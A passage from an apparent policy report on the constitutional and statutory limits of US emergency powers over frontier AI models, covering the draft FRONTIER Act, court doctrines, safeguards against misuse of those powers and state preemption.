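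The fourth step has the best support, because agencies missed their deadlines for both the grid emergency procedures and the cyber reporting rule. AI expertise also goes out of date, so an official who learned the subject in 2024 and then moved to another job would not be much help today. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, told AP that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful.

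The first step of the argument is the weakest, because experts disagree about how soon AI will become so dangerous. But the argument holds even if the probability isn't high, because a few hundred million dollars a year is small compared with the damage from one successful attack on the power grid. The case for hiring people is stronger than the case for stockpiling, because a good engineer can move from cybersecurity to preventing loss of control of AI, while an anthrax vaccine has only one use. Staff can also do useful work in years without an emergency, such as fixing old software in hospitals.

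Governments also often dismantle or neglect their preparedness offices. In 2018 the White House broke up its office for global health security, less than two years before the coronavirus pandemic. Congress responded in 2022 with a law requiring a White House pandemic office, which Wasil and colleagues cited as an example of federal preparedness. By mid-2025 that office reportedly had no staff.

To guard against both failures, a preparedness law could give the office a permanent core staff, funding for several years at a time, and a duty to tell Congress whenever too many posts were empty. The fund would have a fixed ceiling and would expire every five years unless Congress renewed it. Before each renewal, the Government Accountability Office would report on what the fund had bought and whether those purchases were still needed.

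## Constitutional limits on new AI powers

A preparedness office mostly spends money and gives advice, so it raises few constitutional questions. Powers to demand reports, inspect a laboratory or suspend a model raise many more, because they bind private companies. An act of Congress would give the president a far stronger position than Truman had in the steel case. A court could still block an order if the act was too vague to support it or the order violated the Bill of Rights. Courts have decided very few of these questions about AI, so lawyers have to reason from cases about coal, encryption, wind farms and hotels.

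### Clear words for large powers

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of great economic and political importance must point to clear authorization from Congress. A vague phrase that could be read to cover the power isn't enough.

The leading case is *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Clean Air Act required the Environmental Protection Agency to base emission limits for power plants on the "best system of emission reduction". The agency read this to include shifting electricity generation from coal to cleaner sources. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Congress had not clearly given the agency the power to move the whole country away from coal. Justice Kagan, dissenting, argued that Congress uses broad words on purpose because it knows it can't foresee every problem an agency will face. Her argument applies well to AI, because legislators may not have thought of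 the next danger.

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether the major questions doctrine also applies to emergency laws. President Trump had imposed tariffs under IEEPA's power to "regulate" importation. In February, the Court held 6–3 that the power to regulate imports does not include the power to tax them. The government had by then collected more than $200 billion, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026).

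The six justices in the majority disagreed on the reasoning. Chief Justice Roberts, joined by Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, relied partly on the major questions doctrine and refused to make an exception for emergencies. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to decide the case. The Regulatory Review concluded that the doctrine now looks "more tenuous". The law firm Venable (2026) noted that it remains unclear which questions count as major, and whether the doctrine is a strict rule or one of several aids to interpretation.

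That split offers little help to a president who wants to suspend an AI model under an old statute. The three dissenters in the tariff case had all joined the majority in *West Virginia*. Their main dissent argued that the major questions doctrine should have an exception for foreign affairs, but that exception would be hard to apply to an order that kept an American company from serving Americans. The doctrine is therefore a serious threat to a domestic suspension under the Defense Production Act. Lutnick's June order against Anthropic would have been a closer case, because he cited foreign military intelligence.

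A reporting duty is legally safer. *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra 2025) argues that Biden's reporting requirement went beyond what the Defense Production Act allows, partly because it treated AI as a "speculative future threat". But section 705 of the Act expressly mentions reports, and requiring about 15 companies to answer questions is a much smaller step than Biden's attempt to cancel $430 billion of student debt, which was the subject of another major questions case.

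Congress can avoid most of this trouble by naming the power it means to grant. Compare two ways of writing an emergency provision:

- The secretary may take appropriate measures to ensure that AI systems are safe.
- On finding an imminent catastrophic risk, the secretary may order a developer to stop training, deploying or using a frontier model for up to 45 days.

A court could easily doubt that the first version allows a shutdown, but it would have little reason to doubt that the second does. The second also resembles the tariff laws that Roberts cited as examples of clear grants. One of those laws caps a temporary import surcharge at 15% and 150 days, and others require an investigation and public hearings. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act similarly requires a finding, names specific actions and sets time limits.

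Other parts of the bill are less specific. The House text lets the under secretary for AI security write "any other rules reasonably necessary" to run the evaluator program. If an official used that clause to require government approval before every release, a developer would probably win a challenge citing *West Virginia*. Congress should state whether the under secretary may block a release. To meet Kagan's concern, it could define the danger broadly enough to cover new threats and list the permitted remedies exactly.

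### How much discretion Congress may give away

Even if a statute clearly grants a power, the nondelegation doctrine may still bar Congress from handing it over. Under that doctrine, Congress can't give away its power to make laws, but it can let officials fill in the details if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide them. The Harvard Law Review's comment *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) notes that the Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935.

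*Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025) concerned a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service for poor and rural customers, among others. Congress told the commission to collect "sufficient" money from telecommunications companies but set no maximum. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the arrangement 6–3 because the statute specified whom the fund should help and what kinds of service it could pay for. When Congress gives an official a power, it must make clear the general policy and the limits of the official's authority, and it must give more guidance if the power affects the whole economy.

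The FRONTIER Act's test for an emergency order would probably survive a constitutional challenge easily, since the bill defines catastrophic risk with numbers and a list of dangers. The test for routine assessments, whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, is more vulnerable. A developer could object that Congress had left someone else to decide how many lives a medical breakthrough is worth. The government could answer that courts have accepted vaguer standards for decades. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, the Supreme Court's interest in a stricter rule is fading, probably because the same concern is already addressed by the major questions doctrine and by judges no longer deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

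Under the 2025 decision, Congress could also let the under secretary lower the bill's compute threshold of 10^26 operations, which the bill would only let the under secretary raise. The communications law describes the subsidized services as an "evolving level" that the commission updates as technology advances. The Court accepted this because the criteria stay fixed. The bill already contains a suitable criterion, that the thresholds should cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out the others.

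A separate rule limits the power Congress can give to private organizations. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors. Four years later it upheld a law under which coal companies proposed prices and a government agency could approve, change or reject them. The FRONTIER Act's use of licensed evaluators should be constitutional, because they recommend changes and only an official can issue an emergency order. A law that automatically banned any model that failed a private assessment would be much more likely to be struck down. If Congress wants evaluators' recommendations to bind developers, it should have the under secretary adopt each one first.

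Justice Kavanaugh added in a concurring opinion that giving broad powers to independent agencies raises separate constitutional questions. Giving such powers to the secretary of commerce, whom the president supervises, avoids those questions.

### Are code and model weights speech?

The First Amendment strongly protects a scientist who publishes a paper on how to train a model, but its protection for the model itself is uncertain.

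The best-known case on software began when Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The State Department classed such programs as munitions and told him he needed a license. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech. A panel of the Ninth Circuit agreed in 1999, but the court withdrew that opinion so more judges could rehear the case. The government then loosened its rules, and the rehearing never produced a ruling. Other appeals courts have since held that code can be speech, but have allowed the government to regulate what it does when someone runs it.

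*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), which supports restrictions on dangerous models, argues that the First Amendment likely protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. Weights are billions of numbers that no one can read as a message. An open-source developer could reply that no one can read the numbers in a digital music file either, yet a government ban on distributing a song would plainly restrict speech. Researchers also publish weights so that others can study and build on them. No court appears to have decided whether weights are speech.

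Courts may also have to decide whether a model's answers are protected speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that people create with a model, without giving the model any rights of its own. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's replies as speech in a lawsuit over a teenager's death. That was one trial judge's preliminary view, and it concerned a claim for damages rather than a government order.

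### Nuclear secrets and orders not to publish

Some people want the government to classify the most dangerous AI research, as it does with nuclear weapons design. Secrecy in nuclear physics began voluntarily. In 1940 American physicists withheld a finding that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists, relying on a faulty measurement of graphite, turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of, as Mark and Scher recount. After the war Congress made secrecy compulsory. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapons design can be secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government.

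The government tested that rule in March 1979, when it asked a federal court in Wisconsin to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland had written the article from public sources, interviews and tours of weapons plants, without access to classified files. The judge issued a preliminary injunction because he feared that wrongly allowing publication could help cause a nuclear war. In September another publication printed a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped the case. *The Progressive* published the article that fall.

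The case shows that a judge will sometimes stop publication when the feared harm is great enough. It is weak support for classifying AI research, though, because no appeals court ruled on it and the secret became public anyway. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War. To justify such a ban, the government must generally show that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. A paper on how to make training more efficient would rarely meet that test, but working instructions for making a pathogen might.

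An order to stop running a system is easier to defend, because the government can aim it at what the system does. In 1986 the Supreme Court let New York close a bookstore where officials had found prostitution, even though this also stopped book sales. In January 2025 it upheld the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied but accepted the government's concern about the collection of user data. A company could answer that millions of people use its model to write and learn, so shutting it down would burden far more speech than closing one bookstore.

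| Order | Likely strength of a free speech challenge | Drafting that lowers the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stop an agent or training run inside a company | Weak | Describe the dangerous conduct, not the model's opinions |
| Suspend a public AI service | Moderate | Restrict the dangerous function and leave the rest running where possible |
| Block a release of weights | Unsettled | Set a short, fixed delay and make the government go to court |
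| Ban a research paper | Strong | Cover only narrow categories and require proof of direct, immediate harm |

The advice about weights comes from a 1965 case on film censorship. The Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly and then either license the film or go to court, where they had to prove their case and get a prompt ruling. Mark and Scher think a licensing system for AI releases could survive under similar rules. The FRONTIER Act does not follow them, since it generally keeps a developer out of court until the secretary issues a final order. If courts decide that weights are speech, a provisional order blocking their release would be vulnerable. Requiring the government to apply to a judge within seven days, as surveillance law does, would protect the law whether or not courts treat weights as speech.

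### Making companies disclose risks

The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak. Courts are more lenient when a law requires a business to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about what it sells than when it requires an opinion. In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit kept California from enforcing a law that made online companies write reports on whether their services might expose children to harmful content. Those reports were mainly for state officials, so keeping a report confidential does not remove the First Amendment problem.

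Developers could argue that a forecast of catastrophic risk is also an opinion, on a subject experts disagree about. The government would reply that the California law dealt with harm from words and pictures, while an AI statute would concern weapons, hacking and loss of control. Drugmakers must give regulators safety data, and few people consider that forced speech.

A duty to report a stolen model or the result of a completed test is the easiest to defend against a constitutional challenge. Congress can make broader reporting requirements easier to defend by letting each developer state its own conclusions in its own words. The FRONTIER Act largely does this. It penalizes knowingly false statements in a developer's report on a new model but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so a developer would not be fined merely because an honest forecast turned out to be wrong.

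### Hearings that come after the order

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking property, including a company's, "without due process of law". The leading national security case is *Ralls v. CFIUS*. Ralls was an American company owned by two Chinese citizens. In 2012 it bought four planned wind farms in Oregon, near airspace that the Navy used for training, and President Obama ordered it to sell them. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit held that the government had denied Ralls due process. At a minimum, the government should have given the company notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it. The court did not decide whether Obama was right about the danger.

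The June order against Anthropic looks weak by that standard because it came without a written account of the evidence. A due process claim might have been the company's best argument if the suspension had lasted.

The FRONTIER Act's hearings have no exception for classified evidence. *Ralls* also shows how Congress could add one, by letting the secretary withhold classified evidence if she gives the developer an unclassified summary.

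In an emergency, the government can issue an order first and hold the hearing afterward. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors close a surface mine immediately if it posed an imminent danger, partly because the law set specific criteria and provided quick review. In 1988 the Court accepted a wait of up to 90 days for a decision on whether a suspended bank official could return to work. The FRONTIER Act allows at most 30 days from a hearing request to a ruling, well under the 90 days the Court accepted.

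A developer could still argue that a month offline does more damage in AI than in banking, and that the secretary shouldn't rule on her own order. The Court has generally let one agency both investigate and decide, especially when a judge can review the result later. Congress could strengthen the process anyway by requiring a hearing officer from outside the Commerce Department and setting a shorter deadline for reviewing complete shutdowns than for reviewing partial restrictions.

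Mark and Scher also advise lawmakers to say exactly when a developer gains a legal right to offer a model. A company with a model already on sale has a strong claim to a hearing. If a licensing law gave developers no right to release a model until the government had approved it, a company still waiting for approval would have a weaker claim.

### When a suspension might be a taking

The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. This usually would not stop a suspension, but the government could owe a very large sum afterward.

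Two mining cases show when government action is a taking that requires compensation. During the Second World War, the government seized a coal mine to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court later held that it had to compensate the owner. The government also ordered gold mines to close so that their workers would move to more useful mines. The Court ruled in 1958 that this was not a taking, because officials had never occupied or used the gold mines. Suspending an AI model resembles closing the gold mines. Copying the model's weights and running it for the government's own purposes would be closer to seizing the coal mine.

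Developers could reasonably argue that a temporary order taking an AI model offline could destroy nearly all its value, because the model may be obsolete after six months, whereas a gold mine still contains gold when it reopens. But courts look at an owner's property as a whole, and a suspended developer would keep its staff, computers and other models. Businesses also have no right to be paid for stopping a dangerous activity.

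The length of a suspension also matters. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, but it suggested that bans of more than a year deserve special skepticism. Renewals under the FRONTIER Act could extend a suspension beyond a year, so requiring a judge's approval for any suspension that long would reduce the risk of a taking. No court appears to have decided whether suspending an AI model is a taking.

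Disclosing a company's trade secrets can also be a taking. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that the government could owe Monsanto money for revealing trade secrets it had promised to keep confidential. xAI made a similar claim in December 2025, when it sued California over a law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. Congress can lower this risk by saying in advance who will see a company's information and what the government may publish.

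### Inspections and demands for records

The Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, puts few limits on written demands for business records. An agency can generally issue a subpoena without evidence of a crime, as long as the inquiry is within its authority, the demand is specific enough and the records are relevant. It could easily defend a request for an escaped AI agent's logs from one week in July, but would struggle to defend a request for every message an AI company's engineers sent in two years.

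The company must also have a chance to object before it faces punishment. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made it a crime for hotels to refuse to show police their guest registers on the spot. The FRONTIER Act could have a similar weakness, because its clause on evaluators' access has no procedure for contesting a demand before fines of up to $1 million a day begin. The evaluators are private, but courts sometimes treat a private search as the government's own when federal rules strongly encourage it. Congress could let developers challenge a demand in court and suspend the fines until the judge rules.

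Under *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), safety inspectors normally need a warrant to enter a building without the owner's consent. They can get one without suspecting a violation, by showing that they chose the site under a neutral inspection plan. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets officials inspect a company's "premises, or property", as Mehra points out, but those words don't remove the need for a warrant.

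Courts have made an exception to the warrant requirement for a few closely regulated industries. In *Patel*, the Supreme Court listed only four: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. The government could argue that frontier AI belongs with them because it is dangerous. Developers would answer that companies in those industries accept inspections as part of a long tradition of regulation, and that AI has hardly any such tradition. No court appears to have placed AI developers in this group, so Congress shouldn't write a law that depends on the exception. A special procedure for getting a warrant within hours would work nearly as well.

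Officials don't need a warrant in an emergency. Firefighters can enter a burning building and stay for a reasonable time to find the cause, but investigators who return weeks later generally need a warrant or the owner's consent. Under the same distinction, government engineers could probably enter a data center without a warrant to stop an AI agent that was attacking hospitals, but they would need one to come back and search for evidence of negligence.

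A developer's records also contain its users' conversations, which can include medical problems, legal questions and business plans. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a person's location history from a phone company, and a long record of someone's questions to an AI model may reveal even more. Congress could require investigators to leave out users' conversations except those needed to understand an incident, and to get a warrant before reading any that identified a particular person.

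## Keeping the powers from being misused

An emergency order can meet every constitutional requirement and still be an abuse of power. Suppose the secretary of commerce suspends a dangerous model whose developer has criticized the president, and the developer gets its hearing on time. A rival's model has the same flaw but stays on the market because the rival's chief executive is a friend of the White House. The June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models raised suspicion of this kind of abuse, and nobody outside the government could check it.

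An order can also outlast the danger that justified it. Congress tried to prevent this in 1976 by writing general rules for national emergencies, but the rules have mostly failed.

### The National Emergencies Act

In 1973, a Senate special committee found that four national emergencies were still in effect, according to Little on the History Channel's website. President Roosevelt had declared the first during the bank failures of 1933, Truman had declared one during the Korean War, and Nixon had declared the other two. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ended all four and set conditions for new ones.

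Under the U.S. Code's *Declaration of national emergency by President*, a president must specifically declare an emergency before using powers that depend on one. He must immediately notify Congress, publish the declaration, and name the statutes he intends to use. An emergency ends after a year unless he renews it. The strongest check was Congress's power to end an emergency at any time by concurrent resolution, which a president can't veto.

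The Supreme Court removed that check in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha had overstayed his student visa, and immigration officials let him stay, but the House used a statutory power to overrule them. The Court held 7–2 that Congress can change a person's legal rights only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president. In 1985 Congress amended the emergencies law to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, calls the two-thirds majority now needed to end an emergency over a veto "effectively insurmountable". In 2019 both chambers voted twice to end President Trump's emergency at the southern border, but he vetoed both resolutions and Congress failed to override him. Congress did end the COVID-19 emergency in April 2023, but only because President Biden signed the resolution.

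The one-year limit has not done much either. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026), a list from a policy institute at New York University's law school, includes an emergency over Iran that President Carter declared in November 1979 and Trump renewed in November 2025. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* puts the total at 48, though other counts differ by several. The Brennan Center's list also includes the 2001 emergency that kept the export regulations in force. Trump renewed it in August 2025, seven years after Congress passed a permanent export law that served most of the same purposes.

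Renewing an emergency takes little effort. In the 2024 notice continuing the emergency over the September 11 attacks, the president gave a one-sentence reason, that the terrorist threat "continues". The list does record a lapse in 2018, when an emergency over Iranian oil expired for two months because the renewal notice came late.

Defenders of the system can point out that most of these emergencies support sanctions under IEEPA, and that a hostile government may stay hostile for decades. But presidents also use emergencies for domestic policy, as Trump did with the energy emergency behind the coal plant orders. WBHM's *Trump is invoking emergency powers at a record rate* reported that he had declared 21 emergencies over his two terms, compared with 11 for Biden and 12 for Obama.

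The main reform proposals would reverse the default, so that an emergency would end unless Congress voted to keep it. H.R. 3908 would require a joint resolution of approval and restrict the president from declaring the same emergency again without one. The ARTICLE ONE Act is similar, though earlier versions exempted emergencies declared only to use IEEPA, which make up most emergencies. Groups that rarely agree support reform. The American Civil Liberties Union and Americans for Prosperity, for example, signed a joint letter in October 2024, according to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers*. Reform has still not passed, and Diamond expects Trump to veto any bill that reduces his powers.

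That history is a strong argument for putting limits in an AI statute from the start. A president who wants a new power has a reason to sign a bill that grants it with conditions, but once he has the power, he has a reason to veto any conditions Congress tries to add. The general emergency rules would not limit a FRONTIER Act order, because the order would not depend on a declared national emergency.

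### Expiry dates and fresh findings

*The FRONTIER Act* (2026) text from Lori Trahan's office would require the secretary to make a new finding each time she renewed an order. That is stricter than the emergencies law, under which Trump renewed his energy emergency in January 2026 without further explanation.

A secretary could still copy the last finding and change the date. Congress could prevent this by requiring each renewal to include new test results and a description of what the developer has fixed. If the developer had refused to let anyone test the model, the secretary could report the refusal instead.

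Congress could also put an expiry date on the power itself, which section 8 lacks. An expiry date helped curb surveillance after Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 that the government was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. The provision the government relied on was due to expire in June 2015, which forced Congress to vote, and Congress ended the bulk collection. But the same provision lapsed for good in March 2020 because Congress and Trump couldn't agree on terms. A five-year limit on the AI power would carry the same risk of deadlock, so any order already in force should run to its normal end even if the power lapses.

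### Reports on what the secretary did not do

Every six months, the secretary would have to report to four congressional committees on each order, hearing and lawsuit under section 8. The reports would go to the commerce and judiciary committees but not the intelligence committees, although some of the evidence would probably be classified.

The reports also wouldn't reveal favoritism toward a friendly company, because they cover only the orders the secretary issued. If an evaluator referred an imminent risk to her, she could ignore it without telling Congress. The reports should therefore list every referral and explain each decision not to act. The company's name could go in a classified annex if publishing it would help an attacker.

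Someone should also check the explanations. The Commerce Department's inspector general, who investigates waste and misconduct there, could compare how the department treated similar models, but Section 8 gives the inspector general no role. The president can also remove inspectors general. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving Congress the notice the law requires. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate anyone.

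The Government Accountability Office would be safer because it works for Congress and the president can't fire its head. It couldn't overrule the secretary, but within 60 days of an order ending, it could report whether she had applied the same test to other developers. It would need access to CAISI's records, including those on models for which she had not issued orders.

### Harder questions from judges, and a vote in Congress

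Judges usually defer when a president says there is an emergency. Diamond argues that judges should look harder at officials who have repeatedly claimed doubtful emergencies, by hearing witnesses and letting challengers obtain more of the government's documents. This has some precedent. In 2019 the Supreme Court blocked the first Trump administration from adding a citizenship question to the census because the official reason appeared to be a pretext.

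If a developer challenged an order suspending its AI, the judge would normally read only the record the secretary had compiled. That record is unlikely to mention a phone call from the White House asking her to punish the developer. Congress could let developers question officials under oath once they had shown some evidence of retaliation. Officials would object that they couldn't speak frankly during an emergency if they expected to testify about it later. Postponing most of the questioning until the order had ended would ease that concern, but the developer would then get the answers too late to save its business.

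The bill also prevents a defendant from contesting a final order's validity when the government sues or prosecutes it for disobedience. The Supreme Court allowed a similar rule for wartime price controls in 1944, partly because sellers had another way to challenge the prices. A developer could likewise challenge an order by suing promptly after it is issued. But a cloud provider accused of helping to break the order might never have had a reason to sue, so Congress should let it contest the order's validity in its defense.

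Congress could require its own approval for long suspensions. For example, an order might end after six months unless both chambers passed a joint resolution to continue it. *Chadha* would allow this because the original statute would set the expiration and any extension would be a new law. The resolution would need a guaranteed vote that senators couldn't filibuster.

The main objection is that a deadlocked Congress could put a dangerous model back on the market by doing nothing. Members would also be voting on one company's product while its rivals and investors lobbied them. The company might call the resolution a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named party without a trial, though a federal appeals court rejected that argument from Kaspersky in 2018. To avoid an accidental release, Congress could let either a joint resolution or a judge's ruling keep the order in force.

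### Can the decision sit outside the White House?

Congress has traditionally protected sensitive decisions from politics by giving them to commissions whose members the president could fire only for good reason. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court largely ended that option in *Trump v. Slaughter*. It held 6–3 that the president may remove members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had supported dozens of independent agencies.

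Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must be able to remove anyone else who exercises it. An agency exercises that power when it carries out a congressional mandate against private parties, such as by writing binding rules or taking companies to court. A commission that suspended AI models would therefore exercise executive power. On the same day, the Court let governors of the Federal Reserve keep their protection from removal because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI agency wouldn't have.

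Supporters of the ruling can argue that voters should be able to hold the president responsible for a decision as large as shutting down a major AI model. Justice Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the ruling unsettled more than a century of law and would cause "chaos" in agencies and lower courts.

Congress may still be able to protect some officials from removal, because the Court didn't decide whether it can do so for "inferior officers", who answer to a department head or another senior official. A fixed term for CAISI's director might hold up in court, especially if CAISI only tested models and left enforcement to others. Congress can also still require Senate confirmation, though the FRONTIER Act doesn't require it for the under secretary.

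The Congressional Research Service suggests other procedural limits, such as quorums and supermajority votes. Suppose a five-member board, with no more than three members from one party, needed four votes to renew a suspension. The president could fire the members who disagreed with him, but the board couldn't act until the Senate had confirmed replacements. He might challenge the party limit in court. A president who wanted no enforcement could disable the board by firing most of its members. A board like this is therefore too fragile to issue the first order in an emergency, but it could help decide on renewals.

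Federal judges remain independent because they serve for life and the president can't remove them, so *Slaughter* strengthens the case for requiring the secretary to go to a judge within days of suspending a model.

### Exclusive means

Officials can avoid all these safeguards if another statute authorizes the same action without requiring them. Congress sometimes tries to prevent this with an exclusivity clause, which makes one law the only legal authority for a particular action.

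The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 contains the best-known example. Under the act, it and the criminal wiretapping laws were the "exclusive means" for electronic surveillance inside the country, and a court order was generally required. After September 11, President Bush secretly let the NSA intercept Americans' international calls and emails without a court order when it suspected a link to al-Qaeda. The *New York Times* revealed the program in December 2005. The Justice Department argued that Congress had implicitly authorized the program by approving the use of military force in 2001, and that if the 1978 law forbade it, the law was unconstitutional.

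A judge in Detroit ruled against the program in 2006. An appeals court threw out the case the next year because the plaintiffs couldn't prove that the government had listened to them. By then the administration had put the program under the surveillance court's supervision. In 2008 Congress tightened the clause so that only a statute expressly authorizing surveillance could create another exception. The original clause had failed to stop the president for more than five years, though it gave his critics their strongest legal argument once they knew what he was doing.

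The FRONTIER Act's clause improves on this one. It names the president, provides that other statutes don't authorize a covered action unless they expressly refer to section 8, makes unauthorized actions unenforceable, and lets the affected developer sue. The developer will know that the government has restricted its model, so it won't have the problem that defeated the surveillance plaintiffs. A later Congress could still create an exception without expressly referring to section 8, because one Congress can't bind the next.

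The clause is weaker in scope because it applies only when an official restricts a developer's model "in whole or in substantial part" because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

| Federal action | Reason | Would the clause bar it? |
|---|---|---|
| An export order against all foreign users | Foreign military intelligence might get the model | Probably not, unless the developer proves that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason |
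| A Defense Production Act order to stop training | A serious danger that officials expect in two years | Probably not, because the risk isn't imminent |
| A grid emergency order cutting power to a data center | An escaped agent is about to cause a deadly blackout | Probably, even if waiting for the commerce secretary would cost lives |
| An agency's decision to stop using a model in its own offices | An imminent catastrophic risk | Unclear |
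| A White House request to delay a release | An imminent catastrophic risk | Perhaps, but a developer that agrees has little reason to sue |

In the second row, oddly, an official who admits that a danger is distant has more freedom to use other laws than one who says it is close. The third row shows the opposite problem, because the clause could hinder people responding to an attack. Congress should let other agencies act for a day or two to stop an attack already under way, then require the secretary of commerce to take over. It should also state that agencies may choose which models they themselves use.

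Export controls are the most important gap. *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* (Beier and MacCarthy, 2026) argues that a new framework would not matter if the administration kept its "unfettered, opaque export control authority". It calls on Congress to hold export directives to the same standards as the rest of AI regulation. The bill's words "in substantial part" would help a little, because a developer could try to prove that an official's stated reason wasn't the main one, but it would need internal documents to do so.

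Congress could make the clause apply based on what an order does, regardless of why an official issued it. Any federal order that cut off most American users of a frontier model would then have to follow section 8. Critics would say that this leaves the president too little room to deal with an unforeseen threat. They would be right about the first hours of a crisis, but a short exception would address that better than letting the president choose among several statutes with weaker safeguards.

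### Whether states may act too

Preemption raises the same question about exclusivity, applied to the states. Obernolte and Trahan's proposals have answered it in three ways.

| | June draft | July bill | November redraft, as outlined |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws it would displace | Those "specifically regulating the development" of AI models | New duties on AI developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | Only those less protective than the federal law |
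| How long | Three years, unless Congress renewed it | Permanently | Not clear until the full text appears |
| What states could still do | Regulate deployment and use, and apply general laws | Apply general laws, regulate users, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases | All of that, and set stricter rules for developers |

The June version would have preempted the most state law. According to Saxena, Trahan's office said it would displace the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, a California law requiring summaries of training data, and part of another California law on marking AI-generated content. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that the June version's federal transparency and audit duties would have expired after three years, along with its main preemption provision. Bullock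 warned that no existing preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so nobody could be sure how broadly courts would interpret it.

The July bill focuses on the three frontier safety laws, which the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan names as its targets. But its ban on state incident reporting rules covers developers of any AI model, while the federal reporting duty covers only those that train frontier models. A state might therefore be unable to require a report when someone steals a small model designed for biology, even though no federal rule would require one either.

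The bill also leaves unclear whether states can authorize their own emergency suspensions. Section 8's exclusivity clause binds only federal officials, and emergency suspensions are not among the three subjects closed to states. California could therefore try to pass a law letting its attorney general ask a judge to suspend a model. A developer would argue that the law conflicts with the federal system, but Congress could avoid the lawsuit by stating whether states may authorize suspensions.

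Supporters of a single national rule argue that a model is the same product in every state, and that preventing biological attacks is a federal job. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that preempting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, but Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure rests on the group's assumptions. Bullock makes a better argument for federal rules. Illinois requires audits but gave no agency clear power to write detailed rules for them, so auditors may compete to be the least demanding. The Commerce Department has the staff and experience to do better.

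Opponents answer that federal enforcement depends on who is president. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says that penalties can't be "subject to political whims" and that a weak federal law should not displace any state law on frontier AI. Keeping state laws would let a state act when federal officials are protecting a favored developer. States can abuse their power too, since an ambitious attorney general might go after an unpopular company. But a developer facing one hostile state can usually keep operating in others, while a federal suspension applies nationwide.

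*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists the Business Software Alliance among the June draft's supporters and the AFL-CIO, the country's largest federation of labor unions, among its critics. Others take middle positions. Bullock would accept "one-to-one" preemption, in which each strong federal duty replaces only the matching state duty. Beier and MacCarthy would give the federal government sole control over biological and cyber risks but leave consumer protection, privacy and injury lawsuits to the states.

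Under the November redraft, someone would have to decide which state laws are stricter than the federal one, as Broadband Breakfast points out. That would be unclear if, for example, a state required incident reports within 24 hours but asked for fewer details than the federal form. Federal medical privacy rules address the same problem by defining what makes a state law "more stringent", and Congress could do the same here. It could also let companies file one report that satisfies both governments, which would meet part of the industry's complaint without weakening any state's rules.

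### A joint committee on AI

Congress has to notice misuse before it can respond, and few of its members know enough about frontier models to question the secretary's evidence. It faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons in 1946. When it created the Atomic Energy Commission that year, it also created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber and no more than five of each nine from the same party.

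The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", so members didn't have to guess what to ask for. The committee could also write legislation, which joint committees almost never do. Members and staff stayed long enough to learn the subject, and they handled highly classified information. Officials had to submit some important decisions to the committee and wait a set period before acting, which gave members a chance to object.

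The committee's closeness to the commission was also its main fault. The committee championed nuclear power for years, and critics of reactor safety complained that it didn't take them seriously. No other committee had the same access, so few members of Congress could challenge its judgment. Congress abolished the committee in 1977.

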